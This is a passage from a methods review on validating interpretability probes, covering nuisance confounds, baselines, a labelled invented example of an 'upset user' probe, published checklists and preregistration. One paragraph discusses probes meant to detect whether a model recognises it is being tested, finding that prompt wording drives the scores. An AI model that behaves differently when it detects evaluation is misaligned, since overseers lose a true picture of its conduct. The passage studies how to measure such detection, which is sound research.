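| 7. Search the unexplained remainder with unlabelled features | A trained SAE and many hours of reading | Concepts that readers can't recognise, or gaps caused by absorption |
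| 8. Confirm the final description on held-out data | Data that nobody used to form the description | An error common to the old and new data |

The rivals in check 1 should include properties that usually accompany the concept. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, calls such a property a *nuisance* and shows why accuracy can't rule it out. Let T be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 otherwise, and let N be the same for the food. One probe outputs T and another outputs T + 0.6N:

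| Service | Food | T | T + 0.6N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Bad | 0 | 0 |
| Bad | Good | 0 | 0.6 |
| Good | Bad | 1 | 1 |
| Good | Good | 1 | 1.6 |

Both probes score every review that praises the service above every review that doesn't, so both have an AUC of 1. They differ only when someone changes what a review says about the food but not what it says about the service.

For check 2, a random network is often too weak a baseline. Méloux and colleagues also suggest copies of the model with only one block of layers reset, or copies saved partway through training. Another useful baseline is a direction unrelated to the concept. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tried this on probes meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and the unrelated direction reproduced a substantial part of the published scores. The usual test set compares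 multiple-choice questions with real user requests, so a probe can separate the two by their form.

Check 3 needs enough data, because with too little, a linear probe can fail even when the concept is stored linearly. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) provides a detectability threshold for deciding when a failed probe is evidence against linear storage.

Check 4 often takes the most work, but it can also reveal the most. Klein trained probes for opinions of the service on restaurant reviews in which the opinion of the food matched the opinion of the service 90% of the time. For Qwen2.5-7B, changing only the opinion of the food moved the score by 54% to 83% of the distance between bad and good service, depending on the probe, even among probes with statistically equivalent accuracy. Balancing the training data removed most of the systematic effect, though less completely for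 restaurant reviews than for the other datasets.

Clean test data were hard to get, even though people had written the changed reviews by hand. Two language models, acting as judges, both accepted only 41% of the changes as affecting the food and nothing else important. An easier method is to choose the probe that does best on reviews where the two opinions disagree, which requires labels for the nuisance but no rewritten texts. This reduced the average shift in Qwen from 69% to 54%, and to 34% when the candidates included probes with the nuisance direction removed. The method lowered AUC by an average of 0.012 or less, but it removed only part of the shift.

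The wording of the prompts is another condition that shouldn't matter. Noël wrote six ways to announce a test and six ways to suggest ordinary use, kept the tasks inside the prompts identical, and built a direction from each of the 36 pairs. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between the probe's score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending only on the wording. Two published studies had reported opposite trends, and both results fall within this range.

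Four models is a small sample for a correlation, but the correlation also ranged from negative to positive in two other model families. On a reliability scale from 0 to 1, Noël estimates that unlimited test items would raise the score for comparing models only from 0.018 to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.54. Researchers with a fixed budget should therefore add wordings rather than test items.

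### An invented example: a probe for upset users

All the data in this example are invented. A company wants to alert its staff when someone using its chatbot is upset. A researcher trains a linear probe at the end of users' messages, and it classifies 94% of new messages correctly. Before calling it a probe for "the user is upset", the researcher writes down three concepts that fit this result:

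- **User:** the user is upset, whoever is speaking.
- **Present speaker:** whoever is speaking is upset.
- **Topic:** the conversation is about something upsetting.

The researcher then collects dialogues about lost parcels in which the user's mood and the Assistant's mood vary independently. The same probe, without retraining, classifies both characters' turns as "upset" or "not upset".

| User | Assistant | "Upset" on user's turns | "Upset" on Assistant's turns |
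|---|---|---|---|
| Upset | Upset | 95% | 93% |
| Upset | Calm | 94% | 9% |
| Calm | Upset | 7% | 91% |
| Calm | Calm | 5% | 6% |

The last row rules out the topic, because a lost parcel is upsetting but the probe rarely outputs "upset" when both characters are calm. The results on the user's turns can't separate the other two concepts, because the user is the present speaker there.

The Assistant's turns do separate the labels "user" and "present speaker". The probe outputs "upset" only 9% of the time in the second row, where the user is upset, and 91% of the time in the third, where the user is calm. If the four kinds of dialogue are equally common, "user" is right on 51% of the Assistant's turns and "present speaker" on 92%. With only the first and last rows, "user" would have been right 93.5% of the time, and the mistake would have gone unnoticed.

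The researcher next trains a new probe on the Assistant's turns to predict the user's mood. The probe works, and its direction is almost perpendicular to the first probe's. The model therefore has the user's mood available on those turns in a different direction, much like the speaker-relative emotions that Anthropic found in Claude.

The researcher then finds another problem in the remaining errors. When a calm user pastes in an angry letter from a landlord, the first probe's output is "upset" on the letter in 88% of cases, but on the user's own words after it in only 8%. None of the three concepts predicts this. "Present speaker" fails because the user is calm throughout, and "topic" fails because the topic doesn't change after the letter. The researcher revises the concept to "the author of the current words is upset".

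An intervention can test the revision. If the direction means that the user is upset, adding it while the Assistant writes should produce soothing replies. If it means that the author of the current words is upset, the replies should sound upset. Of 100 replies to neutral questions, 71 sound irritable, 4 are soothing and 16 hardly change. The other 9 quote an angry character, which the researcher hadn't predicted. These quotations fit the revised concept better than "present speaker", but the researcher noticed this only afterwards, so it needs a new test.

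Finally, the researcher fixes the description and tests it on chats from another month, including new examples of pasted text. If the description is still accurate, the company can use the first direction on users' own words and the second on the Assistant's turns. Neither direction has passed a test on users who hide their feelings, so the company still can't assume that a user is content when the alarm doesn't go off.

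### Published checklists

Several groups have proposed checklists like this, but few have tried them on new research. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want papers that make causal claims to do five things:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
2. Name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions it needs, such as that a patch doesn't activate an unused pathway.
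4. Test each core assumption, or say what result would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails.

Lin and Liu report that none of 30 papers had a section devoted to such assumptions. This evidence is limited because the people who classified the papers worked from abstracts and basic details, so they may have missed such a section. A smaller audit searched the main text of ten papers and also found none. Lin and Liu illustrate their protocol by applying it to an earlier study, but they don't show that using it from the start improves research.

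*Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) offers a checklist for papers that includes whether their claims are falsifiable. It draws each item from existing work but acknowledges that perhaps no single paper meets them all. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) collects validity criteria for truth probes. Among other things, a probe should work on new phrasings and topics, and should not classify a statement as true or false if it is neither.

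In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) use the dispute over matrices and cosets to argue for shared guidelines. They match common errors with checks, such as testing whether an SAE feature misses cases because of absorption. They also propose a public platform where researchers could post replications and failed results, but have not shown it in use. They warn that passing a checklist can make a study look more rigorous than it is.

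Some checks are easier to automate. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) proposes a stability check for machine-written feature descriptions, in which researchers repeat the evaluation with different random samples and measure how closely the scores agree. In the paper's experiments, the choice of sample was often the greatest source of instability. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tan, 2025) demonstrates an unfinished AI agent that checks whether a study followed its plan and whether its experiments can be repeated.

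### Preregistration in practice

*Preregistration* means recording predictions and methods before seeing the results. Several interpretability projects tried this in 2026. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) lists which predictions passed, failed or could not be scored. It also set seven conditions that would count as strong evidence against its claims, and two occurred. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) publishes every preregistered prediction with its outcome, though it withholds ten of the original files for now.

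The records vary in strictness. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) published seven predictions before its full analysis, but it did not use a formal registry, and some preliminary results were already known.

Failed predictions can be useful. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) set numerical thresholds before analysing its networks, and credits three of its most useful results to predictions that clearly failed. In one case, a fast approximation of patching gave estimates late in training that ran opposite to the effects of real patches. Without a threshold set in advance, a researcher could have weakened the original claim until it fitted the results.

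Preregistration doesn't help if the result depends on an arbitrary choice in the plan. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, preregistered a study of how GPT-2 small completes the sentences about Mary and John. The plan combined seven choices on which published methods differ, such as how to disable a component and how to measure the effect. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then described each circuit by its size and whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers.

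Pairs of combinations gave different descriptions 73.2% of the time. The most common description placed the circuit in early layers and the next most common in late layers. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the descriptions, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed. Random circuits disagreed more often (38.2%), so the method does find something beyond chance. The study covers one small model and one task, but it gives researchers a reason to repeat check 6 with several defensible settings.

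Recording a prediction also can't give researchers a concept that nobody has thought of. Nanda reports that Chris Olah made a correct prediction about Othello-GPT but didn't name the linear variable.
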